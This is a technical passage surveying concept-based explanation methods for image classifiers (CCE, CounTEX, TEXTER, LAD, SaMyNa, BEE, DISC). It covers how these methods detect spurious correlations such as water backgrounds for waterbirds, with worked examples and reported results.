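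Suppose a classifier calls a heron in a forest a landbird, and the concept bank contains only "water" and "forest". The "waterbird" score is 1 below the "landbird" score. Adding a unit of water raises the "waterbird" score by 3 relative to the "landbird" score, and adding a unit of forest lowers it by 2. If m = −1 and d_max = 4 for water, its weight can range from 0 to 1.25. If m = 2, d_max = 4 and d_min = −2 for forest, its weight can range from −1 to 0.

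| Water | Forest | Probability of "waterbird" | Cross-entropy | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | 1.313 | 0 | 1.313 |
| +1 | 0 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.110 | 0.237 |
| +0.5 | −0.75 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.261 |
| 0 | −1.5 (not allowed) | 88% | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.292 |
| +1.25 | −0.09 | 95% | 0.052 | 0.147 | 0.199 |

The three rows at 88% are equally good at correcting the prediction, and the one that uses water alone needs the smallest change. The last row is the best allowed solution. It adds as much water as it can and then removes a little forest, so the explanation is essentially "not enough water".

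About 0.34 units of water would be enough to flip the prediction, but CCE goes further because a more confident correct prediction lowers the cross-entropy by more than the penalties rise. CCE therefore doesn't fit the common description of a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that flips the prediction.

If the same heron is beside a pond in the forest, with everything else unchanged, the classifier still predicts "landbird". The image already has water, so CCE can only remove forest. Removing it to the limit of −1 raises the probability of "waterbird" to 73%, and the explanation becomes "too much forest". The explanations for the two photographs differ, but they describe the same fault in the classifier.

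With two classes and a final layer that computes a weighted sum, adding one unit of the water concept changes the score difference by the same amount in every image. So the explanations of two errors can differ only if the images start at different distances from the boundary or have different limits on how much the concepts can change. An explanation that seems specific to one photograph may therefore mostly describe the classifier. This is convenient for debugging, but it also means that CCE in this layer can't find a feature that matters only in combination with another.

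### Planted correlations and medical images

Abid and colleagues tested CCE on 20 networks with planted faults. Each network learned to recognise five kinds of animal from 750 photographs, and one class always appeared with the same object or setting, such as dogs in snow. They then used CCE to explain 50 misclassified images of that class that lacked the planted feature, and counted how often the feature was among the top three concepts.

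| Method | Planted feature in the top three |
|---|---|
| CCE | 95% |
| CCE with one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% |
| CCE on a network without the planted fault | 4% |
| Three random concepts | 2% |

The simple version, which adds one concept at a time and ranks the concepts by their effect, did nearly as well overall. The full optimisation helped most for dogs with chairs (98%, against 36% for the simple version).

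The comparison with the healthy network matters most, because a method that named snow for every missed dog would be useless. For 17 of the 20 faults, CCE never named the planted feature when explaining the healthy network's errors. But for the fault linking birds and water, it named water for 66% of the healthy network's errors. CCE may therefore name water for birds in a Waterbirds classifier whether or not the classifier has a serious fault.

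CCE's ranking also doesn't show how much a fault reduces accuracy. The network trained on dogs in snow recognised 76% of dogs with snow and 12% of dogs without it. For elephants and buildings, the figures were 82% and 72%. Yet CCE named the planted feature in every error from both networks. When the correlation was weaker, CCE still found the feature in a majority of scenarios once about 20% of the class's training images contained it.

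The medical results are harder to interpret, though they look impressive. In a classifier for 114 skin conditions, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts to remove for 23 of 24 misclassified images of dark skin with allergic contact dermatitis. The training data for that condition had 259 images of the lightest skin types and only 24 of the darkest. For a chest X-ray classifier trained only on frontal views, "lateral view" was the top concept to remove in all 150 misclassified lateral images.

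In both cases, Abid and colleagues chose images that had the feature in question, so CCE could remove it. They don't report how often the classifier failed on comparable images without the feature. The skin classifier was right only 20% of the time overall, and nearly half of the dataset shows the lightest skin types, so it must have been wrong on most of those images too. Dark skin may well have made errors more likely, but you would need the error rates for each skin type to say by how much. Clinicians confirmed that the explanations were plausible, but that doesn't show they were faithful to the classifier.

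CCE also produced some odd explanations for skin images, such as "water" and "ashcan". Abid and colleagues suggest that the vectors for these concepts resemble skin textures for which the bank has no concept, and that users can ignore them. A wrong concept that sounds medical is harder to ignore than "ashcan".

### From single mistakes to a class

CCE can explain a whole group of errors in what Abid and colleagues call batch mode. Instead of separate weights for each image, it looks for one shared list w that minimises the average cross-entropy over all N images:

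(1/N) Σ_n L(y_n, t(b(x_n) + Σ_i w_i c̃_i)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

Using all the missed waterbirds gives a class-level explanation of why the classifier misses them. In the 20 scenarios with a planted feature, that feature usually ranked near the top.

The shared weights hide differences between the errors. If seven of ten missed waterbirds stand in forests and the other three are blurred, batch mode may return "less forest" and give blur a small weight or none, because the average benefit of including blur across all ten images has to outweigh the penalty for another concept. If you then fixed only the forest problem, the classifier would still miss blurred birds.

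Batch mode also averages the limits. In the heron example, the upper limit for water was 1.25 for the picture without a pond and 0 for the picture with one. The average is 0.625, so CCE may add water to a picture that already has it, which the limits were meant to prevent.

Explaining each image separately and counting the concepts is often more informative. A summary such as "forest in 7 of 10, blur in 3 of 10" takes no longer to read and keeps the two problems separate. The calculation takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on one processor. Neither version includes the images that the classifier got right, so you still need to check how it does on other waterbirds in forests. TCAV does include them, but it counts only the direction of the concept's effect on each prediction, not the size.

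### Replacing example images with text

Collecting a hundred good examples of each concept is tedious, and the result depends on which ones you pick. In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) drew two random sets of 30 images per concept from the collection that Abid and colleagues had used. The two CAVs for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of only 0.73. When they ran CCE with each set of vectors, the two concept rankings often barely agreed, even though the classifier and the images being explained were the same.

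Some concepts are also hard to separate because they often appear together in photographs, as grass and the color green do. For a photograph of a green apple on a table, CCE gave a large weight to "grass", although there was no grass in the photograph.

CounTEX gets a concept's direction from CLIP's text embeddings instead, so you can add a concept by typing it. For "striped", it subtracts the embedding of "a photo of object" from that of "a photo of striped object".

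The text directions are in CLIP's embedding space, but the class score depends on the classifier's own embedding. CounTEX therefore trains two small networks, one to convert the classifier's embeddings into CLIP's and one to convert them back. It moves the converted embedding along the text directions, converts the result back, and computes the classifier's new prediction. Unlike CCE, it stops as soon as the prediction changes.

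The conversion loses some information. The errors were between 0.21 and 0.33, on a scale where two images from the same class differ by about 0.7. Part of a CounTEX explanation may therefore come from the conversion rather than the classifier.

Kim, Oh and colleagues compared the concept rankings with lists of attributes that each animal or bird species has. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. CounTEX scored 0.73 to 0.81, and CCE scored 0.58 to 0.71. Because the lists describe the animals, a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on the background would score badly. DiffCAM's scores have the same problem.

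Stronger evidence comes from an example in which a classifier mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros. CounTEX suggested adding "water" and removing "field". After an image generator put the hippopotamus in water, the prediction changed to "hippopotamus". Most rhinoceroses in the training data stood in fields. Later methods such as GIFT work with edited images from the start.

*Text-To-Concept* connects a classifier to CLIP more simply. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fit one linear map from the classifier's embeddings f(x) to CLIP's embeddings g(x), with the matrix W and the vector b that minimise the average of

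‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖²

over the training images of ImageNet. You can then compare a converted embedding directly with any text. When they ranked ImageNet classes by "in a tree", the top ones were indeed animals and objects often found in trees, although the network had never seen a caption.

The map also works in the other direction, from an embedding to words. The last layer of a classifier has one list of weights per class, and Moayeri and colleagues converted these lists and had a language model describe them. People judged that the description fitted the class in over 92% of cases. The method gives a class-level explanation without any images of the class. But because people judged whether the descriptions matched the class, their ratings can't show whether the method would reveal a shortcut.

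### Describing what affected the score

A converted embedding contains everything the network recorded about the image, including things that had no effect on the prediction. In one example, *Text-To-Concept* explained the prediction "cat" with "cushions", because the cat was lying among them. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, try to remove such irrelevant content first. Their method, TEXTER, has four steps:

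1. Use integrated gradients to find the six units in the embedding that contributed most to the class score.
2. Generate an artificial image that activates these units strongly.
3. Convert the artificial image's embedding into CLIP's space with the linear map from *Text-To-Concept*.
4. Return the descriptions closest to it from a list of about 130.

For the cat, the result was "whisker spots". When the classifier labelled a water snake as a stick insect, TEXTER's explanations for the wrong class were "slender antennae" and "slender body segments", and its explanation for the right class was "slithering through vegetation". Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the classifier mistook twigs in the background for legs.

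The artificial images seem to keep what the classifier uses. A ResNet-50 gave 92% of them the same class as the original photograph, but a vision transformer, a newer type of network, did so for only 11%. The vision transformer's figure rose to 99% after first applying a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding so that only a few units are active at once.

The evidence for the descriptions is weaker. In the main test, TEXTER's text matched the artificial images better than *Text-To-Concept*'s did, but TEXTER had chosen its text to match those images. The list of descriptions is also a problem for debugging. A language model writes 100 of them by listing what characterises the predicted class, so for "stick insect" it will mostly list insect parts. The other 30 come from a model that is given the photograph. If the classifier relied on the twigs themselves and none of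 those 30 mentioned them, the closest match might be "slender antennae".

### Concepts without names

Some methods don't use a list at all. CRAFT collects the embeddings of a class's images in a matrix A, with one row per image or part of an image, and approximates it as

A ≈ U Wᵀ

where neither U nor W may contain negative numbers. Each column of W is a direction, which serves as a concept, and each column of U records how strongly the concept is present in each row. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. The program chooses both matrices, so the concepts are whatever patterns best rebuild the embeddings. You then look at the images or patches with high values in a column of U and decide what they have in common.

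*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) allows a concept to have more than one direction. It clusters the embeddings and describes each cluster by the main directions in which its embeddings vary. HU-MCD (2025) builds on this by first cutting the images into segments, to make the concepts easier for people to recognise.

These methods could find something like the blue padding that the aeroplane classifier relied on, because nobody has to add it to a concept bank first. But they output "concept 3" with some example patches, so you have to name the concept yourself, as with a cluster of images.

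Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, add that a discovered factor can highlight the body of a guitar in one picture and the fretboard in another. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), uses almost the same equation but fixes the names first. For each class, a language model proposes 25 visual concepts. CLIP then measures how well each concept fits each part of each image. To point CLIP at a part, the program draws a small red circle there. The measurements form a matrix S that takes the place of U, and LAD only has to find W:

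minimise ½‖A − S Wᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in W

If "water" fits certain parts of the images, W records what the classifier's embedding looks like in those parts. For a new image, LAD keeps W fixed and finds the mix of concepts that best reconstructs the embedding, without running CLIP again.

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with CRAFT and two related methods, ICE and FACE. One test added each method's top concepts and measured how quickly the prediction recovered (insertion). The other removed them and measured how quickly it got worse (deletion). Higher is better in both:

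| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion | Named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 | No |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 | No |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 | No |
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 | Yes |

LAD names its concepts with little loss in performance. FACE did better on deletion, probably because it adjusts its concepts to reproduce the classifier's outputs. When Akash and colleagues let the program choose the measurements freely instead of using CLIP's, the predictions stayed accurate but the deletion results dropped sharply. Tying the measurements to words therefore improves the deletion results as well as providing names.

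The percentages that LAD shows for a single image are each concept's share in rebuilding the embedding, not its share of the class score. The concept "forest" could therefore make up much of the embedding of a heron image and hardly affect the prediction. The language model writes the 25 concepts from the class name. It is instructed to include contextual cues, so it may well list "water" for a waterbird, but nothing in the class name would lead it to list "bamboo".

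### The example images change the explanation

The images that define the concepts can matter as much as the method. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used two collections of labelled images, called probe datasets, to explain one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also an important concept for corn fields.

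The CAVs differed just as much. For 32 concepts that appeared in both collections, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, so they were almost at right angles. Yet each vector recognised its concept well within its own collection. CCE filters its bank by accuracy on held-out examples, but high accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a vector will represent the same thing in another collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. For Waterbirds, you could use the forest and water backgrounds without the birds.

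They also asked whether networks can learn the concepts. If a network is supposed to recognise a bathroom by its toilet, toilets should be at least as easy to learn as bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five main concepts in its explanation, including toilet and shower, all scored lower.

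This doesn't prove that the explanations are wrong, since a network might respond to toilets without separating them cleanly from everything else. But it makes the explanations less likely, because a concept that the network can barely recognise is unlikely to serve as a shortcut.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online and showed them either an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or example images. They then asked them to mark which concepts were in a photograph and guess which of four classes the network had predicted.

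| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Predictions matched | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The predictions in the concept rows follow from the concepts people marked. They were barely better than the predictions people made from ten example images, which took less time. When asked how many concepts they wanted, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest keeping explanations under 32 concepts, but note that developers might accept more complexity than their participants did.

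That limit applies to the concepts you show people. The bank itself can be much larger if the method reports only the top few, as CCE does. A small bank is a worse problem because it may not contain the true cause.

### When the cause is not in the bank

Abid and colleagues repeated their 20 planted tests after deleting the planted concept from the bank. These are some of the top concepts that CCE returned instead:

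| Planted fault | Deleted concept | Top concepts returned |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs on beds | Bed | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dogs in snow | Snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Dogs on sand | Sand | Water, airplane, horse, blueness, mountain |
| Bears with chairs | Chair | Food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |

Describing these concepts as hints is fair for beds, since anyone who reads "sofa, bedclothes, headboard" will think of a bed. For sand, however, you would probably conclude that the classifier relies on water, and you might spend weeks collecting photographs of dogs away from the sea. Mountains could suggest snow, but minibikes and headlights don't.

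CCE does not show when the bank is missing a relevant concept. It always returns the mix of available concepts that works best, and a mix of substitutes can still correct the prediction. In the heron example, if the bank had "boat" instead of "water", CCE would probably attribute the mistake to a lack of boats.

As a partial remedy, MCD adds one more concept that covers all the directions the others leave out. Each direction's contribution to the class score is then its strength in the embedding times the class weight along it, and the contributions add up to the whole score (*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, 2025). If the leftover concept contributes a lot, the other concepts don't explain the prediction.

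You could do the same with a bank of CAVs by measuring how much of a class's weight vector lies outside their span. But a large bank would cover much of the vector by chance. The ResNet-18 that Abid and colleagues used has embeddings of 512 numbers, so 168 vectors would cover about a third of a random direction's squared length. A small remainder is therefore only weak evidence that the bank is complete.

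It is safer to extend the bank with concepts that other methods find. After SpRAy revealed the blue padding in the aeroplane photographs, for example, a hundred padded and a hundred unpadded photographs would have been enough to learn a CAV for it. TCAV could then have measured whether the padding raised the "aeroplane" score across the class.

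## Explaining a classifier while it trains

TCAV can measure a concept's effect at any checkpoint, but methods that start from the classifier's errors depend heavily on the checkpoint. A classifier often learns a spurious feature first and later memorises the training images that don't fit it. Its errors on the training images therefore reveal its reliance on that feature for only part of the run.

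### Why the background comes first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, measured this order on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they tested a ResNet-50 on three versions of its training images of landbirds on land: the whole photograph, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the background alone levelled off much sooner than those for the bird alone.

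They also proved, for a simplified network, that this order turns bias-conflicting images into errors at first. Let β_s be the strength of the spurious feature, β_c the strength of the feature that defines the class, and α the share of images that are bias-aligned. If

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

then training begins with a period when the loss is below log 2 on bias-aligned images and above log 2 on bias-conflicting ones. With two classes, log 2 (about 0.69) is the loss for a 50:50 guess, so during this period the network gets the bias-aligned images right and the bias-conflicting ones wrong.

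On Waterbirds, 95% of the images are bias-aligned (α = 0.95), so the background only has to be 1.11 times as strong as the bird. If 60% were bias-aligned, it would have to be five times as strong. The proof describes the average behaviour of an idealised network and treats both strengths as unknown, so you can't use it to predict how long the period will last.

These errors can disappear as training goes on. The training images used by Sagawa and colleagues included 56 waterbirds on land. The classifier they stopped after one epoch missed about 52 of these, if it did as badly on the training images as on the test images. Their fully trained classifier missed almost none.

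Some repair methods rely on a classifier learning the spurious feature faster than the real one. Just Train Twice trains a first model for a few epochs, treats the training images it misclassifies as bias-conflicting, and gives them more weight in a second run. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) points out that earlier theory had not justified this assumption. In the small problem it analyses, the spurious feature competes with the real one and eventually suppresses it when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

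The order also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD, a simple optimiser, tends to learn the dominant feature first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained models to recognise handwritten digits with an added pixel that revealed the label. Muon learned the digit and the pixel at the same time. That helped when the pixel was bright, but SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature. With Muon, there may be no clear period when the bias-conflicting images stand out as errors.

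Whether a classifier keeps a spurious feature it learned early can also depend on the optimiser. In a synthetic task in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), models trained with two common optimisers, SGD and Adam, both learned the spurious feature early. The SGD model kept it while gradually learning some of the real feature, whereas the Adam model soon dropped it. An explanation made early in the Adam run would have described a fault that later went away.

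*Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before more complex statistics. But it adds that networks may prefer patterns that occur often, which also tend to be simple, rather than simple patterns as such. If so, a network might learn a rare shortcut fairly late, even a simple one like the copyright notice on a fifth of the horse photographs.

### Running a finished-model method on checkpoints

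The easiest way to explain a classifier while it trains is to run a method for finished models on a checkpoint. For example, you could run B2T on the training images after the first epoch, when the classifier still misclassifies most waterbirds on land. That usually gives B2T more errors to caption than a small validation set would.

But the chosen checkpoint has to come after the classifier has learned enough to stop making errors of every kind, and before it has memorised the exceptions.

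A change in score between checkpoints can also have more than one explanation. If "forest" scores 3 at one epoch and 1 at the next, the classifier may rely less on forests, or it may still rely on them but have memorised the clearest examples. With concept vectors, you have to relearn the CAV at each checkpoint, because the embedding space changes as the weights change, and a CAV learned at epoch 1 may no longer stand for "forest" at epoch 5.

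A few methods take training into account from the start. SaMyNa, the method from *Say My Name*, has a rule for choosing the checkpoint.

### How SaMyNa chooses an epoch

Ciranni and colleagues look for the epoch when the classifier is most confident in its mistakes. For each misclassified training image, they calculate a distance:

d = (probability of the predicted class) − (probability of the true class)

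If the classifier gives a heron 0.9 for landbird and 0.1 for waterbird, the distance d is 0.8. If it gives 0.55 and 0.45, d is 0.1. For a correctly classified image, d is 0.

The chosen epoch, t*, is the one with the highest average distance:

t* = the epoch t that maximises (sum of d over all images) / (number of misclassified images)

The idea is that a classifier makes more confident mistakes once it has learned a shortcut than it does before training. You can only recognise the peak after the average has fallen again, so returning to it requires a saved checkpoint from every epoch.

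Because the average covers only the misclassified images, a few images could dominate it late in training. Suppose a run has 50 waterbirds on land and three photographs of landbirds in forests that someone labelled "waterbird" by mistake. The classifier correctly calls these three landbirds, which counts as a confident error. The numbers below are invented, and all other images are classified correctly:

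| Epoch | Waterbirds on land missed | Their average distance | Mislabelled images missed | Their average distance | Average over all missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Without the mislabelled images, the highest average would be 0.60 and t* would be epoch 2, when the classifier misses 45 of the 50 waterbirds on land. The mislabelled images move t* to epoch 8, when only five errors are left, three of them due to wrong labels, so the keywords would come from the wrong images.

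Dividing by the total number of training images avoids this because that number never changes. The sum of the distances is 29.4 at epoch 2 and 3.3 at epoch 8, so epoch 2 scores much higher. If you prefer the original rule, it makes sense to check how many errors remain at t* and look at the most confident ones.

On the real Waterbirds data, the rule selected epoch 6 of a ten-epoch run. Ciranni and colleagues plotted the probabilities that their ResNet-50 assigned to the correct class for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. At epoch 6, the two groups were clearly separated, with many of the waterbirds on land below 0.5. By epoch 10, the waterbirds on land no longer formed a distinct peak. Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, so the rule can evidently tolerate a few. Wrong labels are probably a greater risk in a longer run, where the other errors may disappear before the network memorises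 the wrong labels.

### From images to keywords

With the checkpoint chosen, SaMyNa explains a class such as "waterbird" in five steps:

1. Collect the images that the classifier labels as waterbirds, rightly or wrongly. Reduce the correct ones to 10 typical images.
2. Caption the selected images.
3. Keep the words that occur in at least 15% of the captions, apart from common words such as "the".
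4. Convert the captions into embeddings with a text encoder, and combine them into one embedding for the class.
5. Rank the keywords by their cosine similarity to the class embedding. Drop those below 0.2 and those that only describe the class itself.

SaMyNa finds ten typical images with k-medoids, a clustering method that picks real images so that the rest lie as close as possible to one of them in the classifier's embedding. Captioning only these images takes little enough computation that SaMyNa can use a large captioner, a 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT.

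The 15% threshold removes words that come from a single photograph, which were a weakness of B2T's keywords. When Ciranni and colleagues removed the threshold, the list filled with words such as "coniferous" and "boathouse". When they raised it to 60%, the only keyword left was "water", for waterbirds. Landbirds had none, so that class would have looked free of bias.

The fourth step is the heart of the method. The paper writes the class embedding as a sum over all pairs of a correct and a misclassified image, but this simplifies to

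E(c) = ½ (average embedding of the correct captions + average embedding of the misclassified captions)

E*(c) = E(c) − (average of E over all classes)

The two groups count equally, however many images each contains. You can see why this matters if you describe each caption with just two numbers, one for the kind of bird (1 for waterbird, −1 for landbird) and one for the background (1 for water, −1 for land):

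| Images | Predicted class | Kind of bird | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | Waterbird | 1 | 1 |
| Landbirds on water | Waterbird | −1 | 1 |
| Landbirds on land | Landbird | −1 | −1 |
| Waterbirds on land | Landbird | 1 | −1 |

The average for the predicted waterbirds is (0, 1). The kind of bird cancels out because the correct images show waterbirds and the misclassified ones show landbirds. The average for the predicted landbirds is (0, −1). The average over both classes is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing here, although in real captions it would remove shared content such as "bird". "Sea", at (0, 1), has a similarity of 1 to the waterbird class, and "webbed feet", at (1, 0), has 0.

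Without the misclassified images, the waterbird embedding would be (1, 1) and both phrases would score 0.71, so you couldn't tell the shortcut from the bird. SaMyNa therefore depends on the errors, even though it looks for what the images have in common.

### What SaMyNa found on Waterbirds

The top keywords for waterbirds were "sea" (0.55) and "ocean" (0.54), and those for landbirds were "tree" (0.37) and "forest" (0.36). B2T lists "forest" under waterbirds because it describes the waterbirds that the classifier missed, not the images it labels as waterbirds. In their comparison, Păduraru and colleagues list B2T's "forest" under landbird rather than its original heading.

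Ciranni and colleagues suggest that "sea" may score higher than "tree" because the classifier relies more on the sea, which has simpler visual patterns. The scores are poor evidence for this. With only two classes, subtracting the average makes the two class embeddings exact opposites, so in one experiment "sea" scored 0.53 for waterbirds and −0.53 for landbirds. The scores for "sea" and "tree" therefore measure how close each word lies to a single line in the text encoder's space. With a different encoder, MPNet, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.40 and 0.39.

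The 0.2 cut-off can also exclude relevant terms. "Bamboo" scored 0.16 for landbirds with the default encoder, so it didn't make the final list, even though the dataset has bamboo backgrounds. It scored above 0.2 with two of the five other encoders. Terms that score somewhat below the cut-off are therefore worth checking too.

The classifier had the fault that the keywords describe. Its test accuracy was 95.69% on bias-aligned images and 47.12% on bias-conflicting ones. On CelebA, where the keywords were "woman" for blond and "man" for not blond, the figures were 92.78% and 68.06%. These results confirm that background and gender affect accuracy, but they do not show that SaMyNa's keywords come from the classifier rather than the dataset.

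BAR, a set of action photographs, is a more realistic case because it has no labels for the spurious feature and no proper validation set. SaMyNa found "cliff" and "rock" for climbing, and "baseball", "batter" and "glove" for throwing. Using training errors is an advantage here because a method that needs separate validation images would have had none.

A person still has to decide which keywords describe a fault. Ciranni and colleagues also ran the naming steps on an already trained ImageNet classifier that confused nails with mushrooms. The keywords for nails included "metal" and "rusted", which are reasonable associations for a nail. When the researchers looked at the photographs, they found that the two objects often had a similar shape, with a bulge on top of a thin body.

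### Reading the weights with BEE

SaMyNa can't explain a classifier that makes no mistakes on the available images. BEE, a method by Păduraru and colleagues, instead identifies the shortcut from the classifier's weights. It was previously called WASP, short for "weight space approach to detecting learned spuriousness".

BEE trains a single linear layer on top of a pretrained model such as CLIP, whose own weights stay fixed. This layer has one list of weights per class, and an image's score for the class is the dot product of that list with the image's embedding. At the start, the weights for each class are the CLIP embedding of the class name:

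w_k = M(name of class k)

Here M is the pretrained model, so before any training the classifier compares each photograph with the words "waterbird" and "landbird". Training then moves the weights towards whatever helps predict the labels, including the background. The weights have the same number of entries as CLIP's text embeddings, so you can compare them directly with the embedding of any phrase.

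Păduraru and colleagues get the phrases by captioning the dataset and extracting keywords with YAKE, the program that B2T uses. A language model and a dictionary of word relations remove phrases that refer to the classes, such as names of birds. BEE scores each remaining concept c for class k:

score = w_k · M(c) − (the smallest w_j · M(c) over all classes j)

The subtraction removes similarity that a concept has to every class. The three concepts below have invented similarities to the class weights:

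| Concept | Start: waterbird | Start: landbird | End: waterbird | End: landbird | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lake | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 for waterbird |
| boat | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 for waterbird |
| forest | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 for landbird |

BEE would put "lake" first for waterbirds and "forest" first for landbirds. But the formula uses only the final weights, so part of each score may have been there before training. "Boat" already had a score of 0.06 at the start, because in CLIP it is closer to "waterbird" than to "landbird". Training added only 0.01 to that score, compared with 0.12 for "lake". To find out what the classifier learned from your data, you can also compute the starting scores and subtract them from the final ones.

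Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two sources is an open problem. They think most of the shortcuts come from the dataset, partly because the concepts BEE found on ImageNet also misled models trained independently of CLIP.

With many classes, the subtraction can also give a concept high scores for classes it hardly distinguishes. Suppose "lake" has similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10 to the classes "duck", "canoe" and "lamp". Subtracting the lowest similarity gives scores of 0.20 for duck and 0.19 for canoe. A high score means that the concept separates the class from the least similar class, which may be one that nobody would confuse with it.

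To decide how many concepts to report, BEE sorts the scores, smooths them, and draws a straight line from the highest to the lowest. It cuts the list where the scores fall furthest below this line. If a few concepts score much higher than the others, the cut comes just after the drop.

On Waterbirds, BEE returned "forest", "bamboo", "ground" and "log", among others, for landbirds, and "swimming", "water", "lake" and "lifeguard" for waterbirds. On CelebA, it returned "man" and "hat" for the "not blond" class but nothing for "blond". Păduraru and colleagues consider the empty list correct because they think feminine features don't push the classifier towards either class. SaMyNa's top keyword for "blond" was "woman". The two methods explained different classifiers, but part of the difference probably comes from how they choose and score words.

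The best evidence that BEE doesn't need errors comes from training sets without any bias-conflicting images. Păduraru and colleagues removed all waterbirds on land and all landbirds on water from the training data. They then trained a new linear layer with a penalty for being closer to a listed concept in one class than in the others. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
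|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2% | 9.6% |
| Penalty on random class-neutral concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| Penalty on concepts from Lg, which analyses the dataset | 50.4% | 8.3% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9% | 10.4% |

BEE's concepts helped far more than random ones on Waterbirds, so they evidently described something the layer had learned. The gain on CelebA was negligible. In the same test on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as offensive or not, worst-group accuracy rose from 18.6% to 31.3%.

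BEE also found a shortcut in a classifier of medical notes from chest examinations. The classifier linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding", probably because notes about healthy patients often mention the examination, while other notes name the disease. Adding the phrase to every note lowered the share of disease notes that the classifier recognised by 2.2%. The effect is small, but it makes the classifier miss more diseases, which is the dangerous kind of error.

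BEE depends on how training changes the linear layer's weights, but it uses them only once, after training. You could apply its formula after every epoch, since it needs only dot products. The more serious limitation is that BEE explains only the linear layer, whose weights share a space with text. The weights of a ResNet-50 trained end to end don't, so BEE can only show what a different classifier learned from the same images.

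That can still be useful as a preview. Preparing the concepts for ImageNet took 12 hours, but training the linear layer then took about two minutes per pretrained model. You could get a list of likely shortcuts before starting a run that takes days, then test the real classifier for them at its first checkpoints.

### Acting on the explanation with DISC

DISC, from *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), recalculates its explanation at every epoch and uses it to change the training images. It builds on the observation that a spurious feature usually appears in only some images of a class. For example, only some cats are on beds, while all of them have the shape of a cat.

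DISC first trains an ordinary classifier, then uses the classifier's embeddings and predictions to cluster the images of each class. It combines one cluster from each class into a small dataset called an environment. One environment might contain mostly indoor photographs and another mostly outdoor ones.

At each epoch, DISC computes how the loss in each environment would change the final layer's weights. It then measures how far each class's part of that change points along a concept's CAV. The concept sensitivity is the variance of these values across environments. Suppose the values for "forest" and the class "landbird" are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three environments. Their average is 0.5 and their variance is 0.107. If the values for "beak" are 0.5 in all three, the average is the same but the variance is 0. DISC would therefore treat "forest" as spurious and "beak" as part of the class.

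DISC then blends pictures of the sensitive concepts into images of the other classes. If "forest" is sensitive for landbirds, DISC mixes forest pictures into photographs of waterbirds and keeps the label "waterbird". This makes forests less useful for telling the classes apart. The concept pictures come from a bank of 224 concepts, each with 200 images made by an image generator.

On ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, the sensitivity changed as hoped. The average sensitivity of the three main concepts rose and stayed high under ordinary training, while under DISC it started fairly high and fell almost to zero. This is only moderate evidence, because DISC blends in images to reduce the influence of the concepts it measures.

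The names were less precise on this dataset. Known spurious features include rulers, ink and gel bubbles, but the top concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". Wu and colleagues matched the two lists by appearance, pairing "stripes" with the markings on a ruler, for example. These matches are plausible, but someone who didn't already know about the rulers might not have guessed that "stripes" referred to them.

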